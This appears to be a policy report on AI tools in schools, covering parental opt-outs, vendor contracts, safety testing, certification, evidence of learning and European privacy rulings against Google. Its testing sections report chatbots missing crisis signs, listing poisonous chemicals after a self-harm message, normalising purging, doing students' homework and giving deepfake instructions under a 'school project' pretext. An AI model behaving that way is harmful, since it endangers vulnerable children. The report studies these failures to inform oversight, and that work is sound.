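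Parents without such a law may bring a constitutional claim. In June 2025, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Mahmoud v. Taylor* for parents in Montgomery County, Maryland, who wanted their children excused from lessons that used LGBTQ+ storybooks. It held that the parents would probably succeed in showing that the school board had burdened their free exercise of religion, and that they were entitled to a temporary order while the case continued (Bomboy, 2025, *Supreme Court rules parents can opt out children from LGBTQ storybooks*). The board had originally allowed opt-outs but withdrew them, partly because it said it couldn't accommodate the growing number of requests without disrupting classes (U.S. Supreme Court, *Mahmoud v. Taylor*). A district facing a religious objection to AI therefore can't count on winning by showing that opt-outs are a lot of work.

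*Mahmoud* might help a family that objects on religious grounds to a chatbot discussing sexuality or faith with their child. The family could argue that a chatbot is worse than a storybook because nobody can read its answers in advance. The district could reply that it chose the storybooks for their content, whereas it has no plan for the chatbot to discuss religion. The ruling is much less useful to parents worried about privacy or lost learning, because it rests on religious freedom.

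A lawsuit in Lower Merion, a suburb of Philadelphia, tests whether parents with secular objections have any constitutional right to refuse school computers for their children. Walsh (2026) reports in *These Parents Want to Opt Their Kids Out of Ed Tech* that seven families sued the district on August 26, 2026 for the right to opt out. The lead plaintiff, cardiologist Yair Lev, had used the district's old opt-out policy to take his son off the school iPad. The boy said the time without it was his favorite part of the day because he got complicated math problems to do by hand.

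The families allege that as more parents organized against school technology, the superintendent began denying requests while the policy was still in force. Spotlight PA (2026) reported in May that the district had said opting out wasn't possible. The board repealed the policy in June. The district denies violating anyone's rights, and a board member said the old policy was never meant as a broad right to refuse devices.

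The families rely on the Fourteenth Amendment, under which courts have recognized a parent's right to direct a child's upbringing. They stress that they object to the school's methods, not its curriculum, because federal courts have usually rejected parents' challenges to what schools teach. They can also cite a March 2026 case about children's gender identity at school, in which the Supreme Court said that parents have "primary authority" over their children's upbringing and education. But Rena Lindevaldsen, a law professor who sympathizes with the families, thinks their claim goes a step or two beyond what the Court has recognized. David Rubin, a lawyer whose firm represents 115 New Jersey districts, doubts it will succeed, because courts normally uphold a school policy that rationally serves a legitimate purpose. He is probably right, since a court that let parents refuse laptops because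 of their effects on learning would soon have to decide whether they could also refuse group work or a new way of teaching reading.

Districts seem to offer few AI opt-outs voluntarily. Rubin said his firm's clients don't allow broad opt-outs from school technology, though they may make changes for a student with a disability. In April 2026, the Los Angeles school board voted to clarify how parents can opt a child out of technology at school (del Guidice, 2026, *Nation’s second largest school district moves to limit kids’ screen time*). K-12 Dive reported that the board chose an opt-in for using district devices at home. Both choices concern technology in general. If a school offers only that kind of opt-out, a parent who dislikes the chatbot but values the spelling program must accept or refuse both.

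### How much work an opt-out creates

Separate choices for each tool would suit parents better, but they are harder to run. Take an invented middle school with 1,000 students that uses an AI writing coach, an AI math tutor and an AI reading tutor. Each service can be on or off for a particular child, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible combinations of settings. If 10% of families refuse each service, and they decide about each one independently, the students divide up like this:

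| Services refused | Possible combinations | Students |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 729 |
| One | 3 | 243 |
| Two | 3 | 27 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

A technician who created an organizational unit for each combination would need eight units in every grade, and one combination would apply to only one child in the whole school. In practice, parents who refuse one AI tool are likely to refuse the others too, so there would be fewer combinations. If the same 100 families refused every tool, there would be only two.

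It would also be easier to turn each service off for everyone and create one group per service for the children who may use it. That takes three groups instead of eight units, and a new student can't use any of the services until somebody adds her. The technician would still need to check each child's other groups, since one of them could turn a chatbot back on. Groups in Google's admin console only control services connected to it. If the three tools came from separate vendors, the school might have to record each refusal in three systems.

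Teachers would have more to do than the technician. In a class of 30, about three children would refuse each service. A teacher who used each of the three services once a week would need three alternative activities a week, whether the same three children refused everything or nine different children refused one service each. At 15 minutes per activity, preparation would take 27 hours over a 36-week school year. It could take much less if last year's lesson still works, as it often will.

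The alternative for a child who opts out should teach the same skill and give useful feedback. This is hard to provide when a school uses the AI for its immediate feedback. A worksheet that nobody marks until Friday isn't equivalent to an AI tutor that points out a mistake within seconds, although a short conversation with a teacher may be better than either. In her *Mahmoud* dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned that notice and opt-outs for every lesson that might conflict with a parent's religion would place "impossible administrative burdens" on schools. Opt-outs from three known tools are far easier to manage, but the work grows with every AI tool a school adds.

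### Gaggle and software that runs in the background

Some school software runs without students opening it, so they can't opt out by declining to use it. Gaggle sells schools a service that scans what students write and store in their school accounts for signs of self-harm, violence and other dangers, and alerts staff. In 2025, current and former students in Lawrence, Kansas, sued their district over this monitoring, arguing that it violated their constitutional rights. In Arizona, a family sued the Marana district after Gaggle flagged a threatening email that their son had drafted but never sent, and the district disciplined him for it.

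The scanning comes with the school account, so a student who wanted to avoid it would have to give up the account she uses to hand in her work. Even then, the software could scan what her classmates write about her. Districts also have a serious reason not to let families opt out, because the software might then miss the child in the most danger. A parent's best chance to object is therefore before the district buys the product.

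Oklahoma's new opt-out right wouldn't let parents refuse a scanner that uses AI, because it covers only AI that is designed for students to use and gives them generated content or assistance. A district there would still have to include the scanner in its yearly list. New York City's moratorium is also limited to generative AI, although the city separately forbids staff to use AI to monitor behavior.

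### When a student declines in class

Some students would rather do the work themselves, even if their parents don't object to AI. Jo Anne Simon, a New York state legislator, met students who were testing the city's high school pilots. She said they wanted to think critically and didn't want AI to give them an answer. Oklahoma's law doesn't help a student in this position, since only a parent or guardian can give notice.

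Letting a student decline can be simple. If the class is using a chatbot to find weaknesses in an essay, she can ask a classmate to read hers instead, and nobody has to change her account. But she may not feel free to refuse if she has to explain herself in front of the class, or if she suspects that essays polished with AI get better grades. A school could state in writing that students can decline without giving a reason or losing marks. It could make an exception for lessons about AI itself, such as the two 45-minute modules that every New York high school student must take. Even in those lessons, a student could critique a printed chatbot answer without using the chatbot.

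### What the contract has to provide

Parents and students can opt out only as far as the product's settings allow, so the district should get several commitments from the vendor before it signs.

A district-wide switch is enough for a moratorium like New York's, but the district also needs a separate switch that lets a parent turn off the AI for one child without affecting her classmates. That setting has to stay in place through software updates and the child's move into the next grade. Otherwise her parents may have to opt out again every September.

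A child who refuses the AI should keep everything else in the product, and the district shouldn't pay more because she refused. Google's refusal to separate Search from AI shows why these terms need to be in writing. Her teacher should also still be able to see her work. If the vendor delivers progress reports only through its AI tutor, her refusal could leave the teacher without them.

Parents may not learn until March that their daughter has been using a chatbot since September. The contract should require the vendor, and any company that supplies the underlying model, to delete her AI conversations and anything the AI has inferred about her within 30 days of an opt-out. Her essays and grades should stay, since those are schoolwork and she needs them.

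Turning off the AI on a child's screen doesn't stop her teacher from pasting her essay into another AI tool. A parent who opts out over privacy would reasonably expect the opt-out to cover that too. The vendor can't enforce this on its own, so the district also needs a rule for staff and a way for teachers to see which students have opted out.

### Opt-in or opt-out

A child whose parents never answer gets the AI under an opt-out but not under an opt-in. Some of these parents have no strong opinion, while others work nights, don't read English well or never saw the message.

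An opt-out gives the most protection to families who have time to follow what the school is doing. Even an attentive parent would struggle if the list of tools were long and vendors kept adding AI to products she had already considered. Complaining doesn't always work. Lincoln Restler, a New York City council member, said he received dozens of complaints about children talking to AI programs to learn to read. By his account, the teachers and principal at the school didn't want the program either, but it took the citywide moratorium to end the practice.

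Several groups want districts to decide about AI for all students. Parabola Center's *Student-First AI Policy*, a model policy for districts, would require independent evidence that a product meets strict standards before any student uses it. The center also cites an April 2026 statement in which more than 250 experts and organizations called for a five-year pause on student-facing generative AI. The Massachusetts Teachers Association's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and EdTech Campaign Toolkit* includes a sample moratorium resolution for local unions. District-wide decisions spare parents the opt-out paperwork, and no child has to be the only one in class doing a worksheet instead of using AI. But under a ban, parents who want their children to use AI at school have no choice.

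Bans can also widen gaps in access. A student whose parents pay for an AI tutor at home will still have it, and perhaps an adult to check how she uses it, while a classmate may lose the only supervised AI she had. Innovate Public Schools' *Innovate's Stance on LAUSD's Screen Time Policy* raises a related concern that Los Angeles' limits on screens could reduce access to good tools for literacy and accessibility. New York's exceptions deal with part of this problem, but they don't help a child who has no disability, speaks English and can't afford a tutor.

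How much such a child loses depends on whether the tool teaches her anything. If it mostly does students' thinking for them, the student with AI at home may fall behind instead. Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown professor who supports turning off the most problematic tools, told Klein that she would rather schools or communities set their own policies, because families in a large district want different things. That would give parents more influence, but access to AI might then depend on which school a child attends.

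Requiring parents to opt in can also leave students without access to a tool. If a third of permission forms never come back, a third of the class can't use it, even though few of those parents may object. The teacher may then drop it for everybody. Schools could get more forms back by sending them in the family's language and following up by phone, but this takes staff time that poorer districts may not have.

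A school should choose its default according to the risk. An opt-out is probably enough for a 17-year-old who uses a well-tested math tutor for 20 minutes a week, provided the student can also decline. Before a seven-year-old uses an open-ended chatbot, the school should get a parent's consent and plan a lesson that works just as well without the chatbot.

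## How AI products are tested before schools adopt them

A school can call an AI math tutor "well tested" only if someone has checked how it behaves with students. Contract terms such as a ban on chatbots that encourage emotional dependence are also hard to enforce if nobody checks what the chatbots tell children. District reviews focus on privacy and security, so evidence about a product's answers usually has to come from advocacy groups, governments, researchers or the vendor.

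### What a useful test includes

Testers can't learn much about a chatbot from one good answer, because the chatbot may answer the same question differently next time and its replies depend on the conversation so far.

A tester first needs to invent students of different ages. Their accounts should have the same age labels and district settings as real students' accounts, because a vendor may apply stricter rules to a child's account than to an adult's. A district that plans to use a chatbot in every grade might invent a 7-year-old, a 12-year-old and a 16-year-old and compare the chatbot's answers to each.

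Some test conversations have to be long, because a chatbot that would recognize a sign of suicide risk in a single message may miss it in the middle of a math lesson. For example, a 12-year-old might ask for help with fractions, mention that she isn't sleeping, return to fractions and, twenty messages later, write that her family would be better off without her.

The test messages should cover the most serious risks, such as suicide, eating disorders, drugs and sexual exploitation, even though few students will raise them. They should also include homework, to see whether the chatbot simply does it, and many ordinary questions, to see whether it raises false alarms. If the district uses monitoring software like Gaggle, the tester should warn the school counselors first.

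A handful of test messages isn't enough to show that a chatbot rarely misses a crisis. If it misses one crisis in 20, a tester who tries 20 different messages still has a 36% chance of seeing no misses (0.95^20). She would need 59 messages in a row without a miss to be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below one in 20. She would have to repeat the test when the vendor changes the model.

### Common Sense Media's tests of Google

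The best-known tests of school AI come from Common Sense Media, whose *Gemini K–12* (January 2026) rated the school version of Google's chatbot "High Risk" overall. The testers used accounts labeled under 18 and covered 13 mental health topics. Gemini recognized some clear signs of crisis in short chats but often lost track of them in longer ones. In one test, it correctly raised a concern about symptoms of psychosis, then backed down when the tester insisted nothing was wrong. In another, it responded well to a statement about self-harm but listed poisonous household chemicals in the next exchange.

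Gemini also wrote at an 11th-grade level on average, which is too hard for most students. Even its Guided Learning mode would write a whole essay on request. But it refused romantic role-play and ended some conversations it classified as unsafe.

The same report rated Gemini's data handling "Low Risk." A review limited to privacy and security, like New York City's ERMA, could therefore have approved the chatbot without finding any of the problems above. The report describes those problems mostly through examples, so it is hard to tell how common they were.

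For Common Sense Media's *Google Search* (2026), testers ran more than 2,600 searches and chats between May 19 and July 1, using accounts for two fictional children, aged 11 and 15. They tested AI Overviews and AI Mode separately and, for each, identified 214 messages that clearly called for a crisis line or a medical referral. The table shows how often each feature provided one.

| Subject of the message | AI Overviews | AI Mode |
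|---|---|---|
| All 214 clear cases | 58% | 77% |
| Suicide | 71% if explicit, about 50% if indirect | 96% |
| Eating disorders | 38% | 65% |
| Psychosis | 47% | 89% |
| Drugs and alcohol | 63% | 77% |

Common Sense Media's pass mark of 95% allowed about 10 misses in 214. AI Overviews missed about 90 and AI Mode about 49. Some replies were worse than no reply. During a series of searches about losing weight, a tester wrote about feeling better after vomiting, and the AI Overview described this as "completely normal."

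The group concluded that Google's AI search failed in all five severe-harm categories: suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, dangerous substances, delusional beliefs, and sexual exploitation, which includes deepfakes. Both features gave instructions for making deepfakes, more consistently when the tester claimed to be working on a school project. The overall rating was "Unacceptable Risk," the lowest available. The group didn't average the results, so that good ones on gender bias, for example, wouldn't cancel out bad ones on suicide.

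The single rating covers two features that performed very differently. AI Mode passed the 95% mark on suicide, but AI Overviews caused the product to fail that category. The homework problem was with AI Mode, which completed all 180 assignments testers gave it, half math problem sets and half humanities essays. Blocking only AI Mode, as Los Angeles did at the start of the school year, stops it from doing students' homework but leaves them with the feature that handled crises worse.

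Google rejected the findings. It called the searches "ambiguous and contrived" and pointed out that parents can turn Search off (Grabenstein, 2026, *Google's AI search features pose 'unacceptable risk' to children, new report finds*). It also said that it couldn't reproduce many of the answers, that its own tests had produced better ones, and that wrongly assuming a child is in crisis can do harm (Klein, 2026, *Scathing Analysis Concludes Google Search's AI Tools Are Bad for Kids*).

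As Google says, the testers wrote the messages themselves, so the 58% doesn't measure how often AI Overviews help real children in crisis. But tests for rare disasters have to be contrived, as crash tests are. The failure to reproduce answers proves little, because answers vary between attempts. In the history tests, 43% of repeated questions got materially different replies. Google had also changed some responses after seeing a draft of the report. Common Sense Media notes that Google publishes no safety results by age, so outsiders can't check its better results.

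The report gives the rate of missed crises but not the rate of false alarms, and a school would need both. Common Sense Media argues that offering crisis help to someone who doesn't need it is harmless, but the research it cites is about asking people whether they are suicidal. An unnecessary hotline number at the top of a search page probably does little damage, but an unnecessary alert to a school counselor takes up the counselor's time. Suppose students send a chatbot 20,000 messages a week, of which 10 show real distress. A detector that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce about 200 false alarms a week and 9 or 10 real ones.

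The search tests used family accounts, so a school account with different settings might get different answers. Common Sense Media also discloses that its testing institute takes money from industry, including makers of products it evaluates. It says funders have no say in the results, and its assessment of Google shows little sign of favoritism.

### Official standards and certification marks

A poor rating from Common Sense Media can embarrass a vendor, but schools don't have to follow it. Governments could give tests more authority. England has published national standards for AI products in schools, while Australia and New Zealand share an assessment service called Safer Technologies 4 Schools (ST4S). American districts mostly have voluntary private certifications for vendors.

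| | Who checks the product | What they check | Does failing stop a school from buying it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media's ratings | Its own testers | Answers given to invented children, and the product's design | No |
| England's standards | Mainly the vendor | Safety, privacy, and effects on thinking and emotions | No |
| ST4S | Assessors, working from the vendor's answers and documents | Security, privacy and online safety | Yes, in the state of Victoria |
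| US certification marks | Private organizations | Depends on the mark | Usually not |

The English standards are the most ambitious about what a product should do. Under the Department for Education's *Generative AI*, updated in January 2026, a chatbot should by default start with hints and show a full solution only after the student has made a genuine attempt. It should avoid phrases like "I think" that make it sound like a person, enforce time limits that students can't bypass, and alert the school's safeguarding lead (the person responsible for child protection) to signs of distress. Vendors should test each new version before releasing it. All 180 of the assignments AI Mode completed would fail these standards.

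But the standards are guidance, and they don't name an outside body to do the testing, so vendors can assess themselves. Teachmate (2026), whose AI tools for teachers are in 2,300 schools, published a table explaining how it meets every standard. Its chief executive and technology chief had helped the government develop the standards. Oak National Academy, which produces lesson materials, claims to go further in a post by Urquhart, *How our AI tools exceed the DfE’s latest safety standards*. Both claims may be true, but a school has to read each vendor's explanation and decide whether to believe it.

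The standards are also still rather abstract. The University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* invites people to send in imagined examples of what the standards would mean in practice. In April 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the government was making sure that schools and parents consented to AI features in Google's school software, and the minister referred to the standards in reply, according to Parallel Parliament's *Primary Education* (2026).

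A vendor seeking a Safer Technologies 4 Schools (ST4S) assessment fills in a detailed questionnaire and supplies evidence, then receives a draft report with a rating of low, medium or high risk or "non-compliant," according to a New Zealand Ministry of Education video for suppliers. For AI products, the *ST4S Framework v2024.1* (2025) requires testing for inappropriate output, leaks of personal information and "jailbreaking," which means tricking a chatbot into ignoring its rules. It also requires vendors to leave users' data out of AI training by default.

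In Victoria, a public school may not buy or renew software that ST4S has rated high risk or non-compliant, or whose vendor declined to take part. The Victorian Department of Education's *ICT Software in Schools* gives schools that already use such a product 12 months to move to a safer one. The rule also covers free products, which fall below American purchasing thresholds. The department's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* policy applies the same rule to AI tools. In the United States, by contrast, a vendor that refuses an assessment may not lose any customers.

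Victoria's rule has two large gaps. Schools may use a product before ST4S has assessed it, as long as they request an assessment, and software that the department supplies is exempt. The April 2025 version of Safer Technologies 4 Schools' *ST4S Excluded / High Risk List* also excludes some kinds of AI from assessment, including general chatbots that weren't designed for schools and services that give mental health advice. The exclusions are a sensible warning, but it is unclear whether Victorian schools should treat an excluded chatbot as forbidden or merely unassessed.

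In the United States, a quality mark may cover privacy, accessibility or evidence of learning, and a product can earn a mark for one without being tested on the others. The *State Education Agency Resource Guide* (2026), from the nonprofit education consultancy Bellwether, recommends the "Evidence-Based" indicator from SETDA, an association of state education technology officials. The indicator comes with questions for vendors and a list of outside organizations that validate their evidence.

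Those questions follow the four levels of evidence in the federal Every Student Succeeds Act. The top level requires a well-run randomized experiment. The lowest, "demonstrates a rationale," requires only a research-based reason to expect the product to work and an effort to study it. Bellwether thinks the two lower levels suit AI tools because the tools change so fast. That is realistic, but a board member who hears that a product "meets federal evidence standards" should ask which level it meets, because a product can meet the lowest without anyone having shown that it works.

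### Evidence that students learn

A chatbot that passes every safety test may still not help students learn. In a Stanford University review from November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues looked for studies that could show whether AI caused students or teachers to do better. By the end of June, their collection held 1,686 papers on AI in education, and 52 met their standard for strong causal evidence. Many of the others, such as surveys and literature reviews, were not designed to test cause and effect. Of the 52, 42 examined tools that students use, and only five of those 42 took place in American schools.

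In these trials, AI was more likely to help students when they used it to understand something than when it produced the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. In one experiment, American high school students who used an interactive AI tool did better than classmates who used a digital textbook, both immediately and several days later. In other trials, AI tutors were no better than ordinary online practice.

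One study of a math platform shows how AI can harm learning without anyone noticing. After ChatGPT's release, students began spending less time on word-based problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs. They then did worse on word-based problems relative to graph problems on supervised tests. The practice records would have looked fine to a teacher, perhaps even better than before.

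Students often liked learning with AI even when it didn't help them learn more, so a district that judges a pilot by a satisfaction survey may buy a product that doesn't work. The review also found no evidence yet on whether gains last. Some follow-up tests came three days to a week after the lesson, which is too soon to show effects over a school year.

A district can run its own trial, but the trial needs more students than many pilots have. Moving an average student from the 50th percentile to the 58th would be a good result for tutoring software. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, a simple experiment needs about 390 students who use the software and 390 who don't. Sumner County first tried Coursemojo in one classroom for five days, which was enough to show whether the software ran smoothly but not whether it improved students' reading. Its second trial was more promising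 because half of the sixth-grade classrooms used the tool and the other half could serve as a comparison, as long as the district hadn't given the tool to the most enthusiastic teachers. Allentown's pilot had 1,048 students but only 17 teachers, so a few very good teachers could have distorted the result.

Few districts will do this for every product. Bellwether offers five "signals of quality" that a buyer can look for instead:

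- The product aims at a particular learning outcome.
- Students still have to do the hard thinking.
- It fits the way the school already teaches.
- Its technical design keeps poor answers to a minimum.
- The vendor is likely to stay in business.

The last of these might have helped Los Angeles avoid some of its trouble with AllHere. Anyone with a test account can easily check the second by pasting in a worksheet and reading the response. The others depend more on what the vendor says in an interview, and a good salesperson can describe sound teaching methods that the product doesn't follow. Bellwether also suggests tying the contract to results, using measures of success that both sides agree on at the start. Someone still has to measure the results, but this gives the vendor a reason to care whether students learn.

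### Should evidence come before any student uses a product?

The Parabola Center's Student-First AI Policy, written with Fairplay and the Critical Internet Studies Institute, would reverse the usual order by requiring independent evidence of a product's safety, privacy and effectiveness before students use it. A district with such a policy could refuse a chatbot without having to prove that it is harmful. The center also suggests that parents ask any district with lower standards to justify them.

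One objection to requiring strong independent evidence is that hardly any product could pass. There are only five strong studies of student tools in American schools, while an average district uses about 3,000 digital products. Some of the existing research wouldn't count as independent because companies took part in it. For example, Google researchers produced one of the studies that found learning gains. A large company can pay outsiders to run a proper trial, but a small company with a better tutor might not be able to afford one. A strict rule could therefore favor large companies, which its supporters trust least.

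The center accepts that its standards are high but argues that children's education justifies them. Supporters could add that a shortage of evidence is a reason to wait, since a district may not lose much by refusing a product that no one has shown to help. That argument is strongest for young children and open-ended chatbots, and weaker for a narrow tool that gives feedback on fractions, where the worst likely outcome is some wasted time.

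A bigger difficulty is that researchers can't find out whether students learn from a product until some students use it. If every district waited for another to go first, there would never be any evidence. Safety can be tested before then, because testers can use invented children. A district could therefore require independent safety tests before any student logs in, and then allow a limited trial, with parents' consent and an end date, to find out whether students learn from the product. This is looser than the center's policy but much stricter than what most districts do now.

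A district should find out who paid for the evidence about a product, no matter who supplies it. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a checklist for high-risk AI that would require districts to record who validated the product, whether the tester has a financial interest in the sale, and how often the product makes mistakes. Common Sense Media's search report would help a district complete the last item, unlike many vendors' brochures.

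### How long a rating stays valid

According to Safer Technologies 4 Schools' *How long is an assessment valid for?*, an ST4S assessment is valid for two years, or less if the product changes significantly. The vendor is responsible for reporting such changes, and vendors that display the ST4S badge must also complete a self-check every year. Two years is reasonable for checking where a company stores its data, for example, but far too long for a chatbot's answers, because the vendor may replace the model several times in that period and may not regard a new model as a significant change.

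Common Sense Media wants Google to retest its search features every three months and publish the results until it has fixed the failures. Common Sense Media's own ratings can also go out of date. When Google opened Gemini in Classroom to children that August, the group cited its "High Risk" rating from January. The warning was reasonable because nobody had published a newer test, but the rating was seven months old and Gemini may have become better or worse since then.

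A better approach is to test a product each time it changes. Software developers use regression tests, which repeat the same checks after every update to catch anything that has stopped working. Bellwether suggests asking vendors whether they run these tests when they change a model or its instructions, and asking to see the results. A district can also keep a small set of its own tests. If a tester posed as two invented students and sent 60 messages three times as each, they would collect 360 replies, which would take six hours to read at a minute each. A district could manage this for the two or three chatbots it relies on most, but not for 3,000 products.

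The district should save the replies, since it may never get the same ones again, and keep some of the test messages secret. A vendor that knows the exact wording of a test can fix those answers without making the product any safer. The changes Google made after reading the draft report may have been real improvements, but rerunning the published examples wouldn't show whether they were. New messages about the same problems would be a fairer test.

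Testers also need accounts that stay open. Google flagged and removed many of the accounts Common Sense Media used, presumably because they seemed to belong to children in trouble or people misusing the service. A district could avoid this by getting the vendor's written permission to test at any time, without telling the vendor which accounts belong to testers.

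## Buying together and setting conditions on funding

The United States has more than 13,000 school districts, and many of them separately review the same products and negotiate with the same companies. Suppose a vendor sells to 2,000 districts of equal size. If one district won't sign without a ban on AI training, the vendor can refuse and lose only 0.05% of its sales, which may be less than the legal fees for negotiating the change. If 500 districts demand the ban together, the vendor would risk losing a quarter of its sales by refusing.

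A very large buyer can get such a term on its own. California State University's 2025 contract with OpenAI, worth nearly $17 million, bars the company from training its models on student data, according to The Markup's *California tried to protect students' data. Tech companies found loopholes* (2026). Small districts can't offer nearly that much.

### One privacy agreement for many districts

American districts already share much of the work of writing contracts. The Student Data Privacy Consortium, whose members include districts, state agencies and vendors, publishes a model data privacy agreement that any district can use. When members began drafting a national agreement, thirteen states had very similar ones, according to *National Data Privacy Agreement v2* (2025), a usage guide from the consortium's parent organization, the Access 4 Learning Community. The first national version came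 out in 2020.

One district's signature can help many others. Suppose Carver, an invented district, wants an AI writing coach:

1. Carver and the vendor complete the model agreement, which lists the products it covers and the data they collect.
2. The vendor also signs a form called Exhibit E, which offers the same privacy terms to other districts, usually in the same state.
3. Carver uploads both documents to the consortium's online registry.
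4. Ashby, a district with one technician, finds the agreement, signs Exhibit E and gets the same protections without negotiating.

Exhibit E covers only privacy, so Ashby still has to agree on a price. In California's version, the offer expires after three years, and the vendor can withdraw it earlier if the law or the product changes materially. Adding a chatbot might well count as a material change, which would let the vendor withdraw the offer just as other districts became interested.

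Sue Thotz of Common Sense Media told Sequeira that checking every vendor's legal compliance is "a tall order" for stretched districts, and pointed to the California agreement as a way to reduce that work. Such agreements can also cover companies that don't think of themselves as school vendors. In *Testimony to the Vermont House Commerce Committee*, Wallis (2026) attached an agreement his district had signed with Corel, which makes general-purpose design software. His district pays a nonprofit cooperative $1 per student per year to negotiate its agreements and watch for breaches and changes in vendors' terms. For a district of 1,500 students, that is $1,500 a year, far less than a privacy officer's salary.

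The published totals count agreements rather than vendors, so it is hard to tell how many vendors have signed. If one vendor signs with Carver and 200 districts join through Exhibit E, that can add 201 agreements. The totals also differ, possibly because of different dates or ways of counting. The Student Data Privacy Consortium reports more than 222,000 agreements since 2016, Wallis gave 275,000, and CPO Magazine's *Privacy Shouldn't Depend on Your ZIP Code*, by a director at a Washington State school cooperative, gives 131,000.

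Most of the digital tools a district uses probably have no agreement of this kind. The California Student Privacy Alliance has listed 449 participating districts and 9,379 agreements, or about 21 per district. New York's page on the Student Data Privacy Consortium registry lists 676 districts and 49,752 agreements, or about 74 per district. One agreement can cover several products, but an average district has about 3,000 digital tools.

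The consortium estimates that shared agreements have saved districts and vendors $111 million. It assumes that each side would otherwise have spent an hour on every agreement, at $250 an hour. This probably overstates the savings for districts that would have just clicked "accept," though those districts gained better terms instead.

Shared paperwork doesn't give districts much more bargaining power. If a vendor refuses to sign California's agreement, the consortium "may be able to" supply material explaining its value, according to an FAQ from CETPA, an association of school technology staff. The other districts haven't promised to stop buying from that vendor, so the vendor risks losing only the business of the district that asked it to sign.

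### What the shared agreements require of AI

The current version of the national agreement, published in November 2025, does not mention AI, machine learning or model training, according to EdLaw's *NDPA v2.2 Standard*. California added an AI addendum to its version in January 2025. The table compares the national text (Williams's *Standard Student Data Privacy Agreement*) with California's (the Student Data Privacy Consortium's *Standard Student Data Privacy Agreement*, 2025).

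| | National agreement, version 2.2 | California agreement, version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Training AI on identifiable student data | No specific ban, but the vendor may use the data only to provide the service | Banned without the district's written consent |
| Improving products with data that no longer identifies students | Allowed | Allowed |
| A new AI product from the same vendor | Joins the agreement after 30 days' notice unless the district objects | Covered automatically unless the agreement excludes it |
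| Wrong or biased answers | No terms | The vendor must monitor errors and audit for bias |
| Checking the vendor's security | The district can get the vendor's own audit report, with redactions | The district can carry out an audit once a year |

The 30-day rule is less useful than it looks. If a district doesn't answer the vendor's notice, the privacy terms cover the new product, which is usually what the district would want. If the district objects, the product stays outside the agreement, but that clause doesn't require the vendor to turn it off. Students might still be able to open a chatbot that the agreement no longer clearly covers, so the district should also block the product in its admin console.

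California's addendum is stronger but loosely drafted in places. One clause lets a district consent to AI training, while another bans training without mentioning consent. Vendors must tell districts when they add AI to a feature, but the addendum sets no deadline. They must also use industry-standard methods to reduce "hallucinations" (false answers that look correct), but no error rate counts as a breach. Both agreements still let vendors use anonymized essays for product development, whereas the standard from the teachers' union's AI academy forbids training on them.

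The most practical part of the addendum is a form on which the vendor ticks the kinds of AI it uses, their purposes and the student data they need. A technician could check the completed form against a test account. The options range from chatbots to "dimensionality reduction," a statistical technique that few school board members would recognize.

Districts elsewhere have written their own AI terms. A Colorado agreement published by Wilson Language (2026) adds a ban on using student data to train AI. Prince George's County Public Schools' *Artificial Intelligence Declaration Addendum* requires vendors to name their AI models and describe where the training data came from. But under the consortium's rules, if a district makes changes that its state alliance hasn't approved, other districts can't join its agreement through Exhibit E, so a district that negotiates a better AI clause may be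 unable to share it.

Alliances can attach a supplement to every agreement in their state, but the usage guide tells them to include only terms that a law or regulation requires. Once a legislature bans AI training on student data, as California's has, effective January 2027, the alliance has a clear basis for adding the ban to every new agreement.

### The Dutch settlement with Google

Dutch schools and universities shared the work of negotiating with Google as well as the paperwork. Two cooperatives represented them, SIVON for schools and SURF for universities. In 2021, 52% of primary schools and 36% of secondary schools in the Netherlands used Google Workspace, according to Privacy Company's *Google mitigates 8 high privacy risks for Workspace for Education* (2021).

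The first step was a data protection impact assessment, a study of the risks to people whose data an organization handles. Privacy Company, a Dutch consultancy, completed it for two universities in June 2020 and identified ten high risks. Several concerned diagnostic data, the records of how each person uses the software. Ministers explained in a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that Google claimed the right to decide what to do with these records and could change its terms without asking anyone.

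By March 2021, a first round of talks had dealt with only two of the ten risks. On March 4, SIVON and SURF asked the Dutch data protection regulator for advice, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies* (2021). On May 31, the regulator advised schools and the two education ministers to stop using Google Workspace before the new school year if the problems remained.

In the Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science's *Digitale leermiddelen* (2021), the ministers announced an agreement with Google on July 8. Google agreed to handle diagnostic data on the schools' behalf and for only three purposes. It had previously allowed itself 17 purposes and could change the list. It also promised to explain what data it collected and to build a tool for administrators to check that explanation against the stored data. These commitments covered both the free and paid versions.

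Under the deal, each school still had to accept the new contract, change its technical settings and assess the risks for its own pupils, according to SIVON's *Continuing to use Google Workspace for Education* (2021). Schools also had to block YouTube and other additional services, because Google could still use data from those services for 33 broad commercial purposes. Pupils could still use Search, but Google signed them out first. Better terms for Chromebooks and the Chrome browser would come only with a later version.

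A settlement like this needs regular checking. In *New findings verification review Google Workspace Enterprise*, Nas and Terra (2024) reviewed Google's parallel deal with the Dutch central government. They concluded that Google had removed nine high risks or reduced them to low ones, but they also found five new ways of processing data that could create high risks. The review covered the business version of Workspace, so its findings may not apply to the version schools use.

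### Denmark's Chromebook orders

The Danish case began in Helsingør, a city north of Copenhagen, where a father complained in 2019 that his son's school Google account had exposed the boy's name on YouTube. In September 2021, Datatilsynet, the Danish data protection regulator, ordered the city to assess the risks of its schools' Chromebooks and Google Workspace. The regulator found the city's assessment inadequate, and on July 14, 2022 it banned the city from using Workspace to process personal data.

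The ban came shortly before Helsingør's new school year. Datatilsynet upheld it in August but suspended it on September 8 so that the city could use the software while it fixed the problems. By then the dispute affected much of the country, because municipalities run Denmark's public schools and many others used the same products. Their association, Local Government Denmark, took up the negotiations with Google.

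In January 2024, Datatilsynet, Denmark's data protection regulator, issued orders to 53 of the country's 98 municipalities. It accepted that they could give Google pupils' data to run the service and keep it secure. But it found that they had no legal authority to hand over data that Google used for its own purposes, which were to improve Workspace, the Chrome browser and the Chromebook operating system. The regulator gave them until August 1 to comply and described three solutions. The municipalities could stop sending the data, Google could stop using it for those purposes, or parliament could pass a law allowing it.

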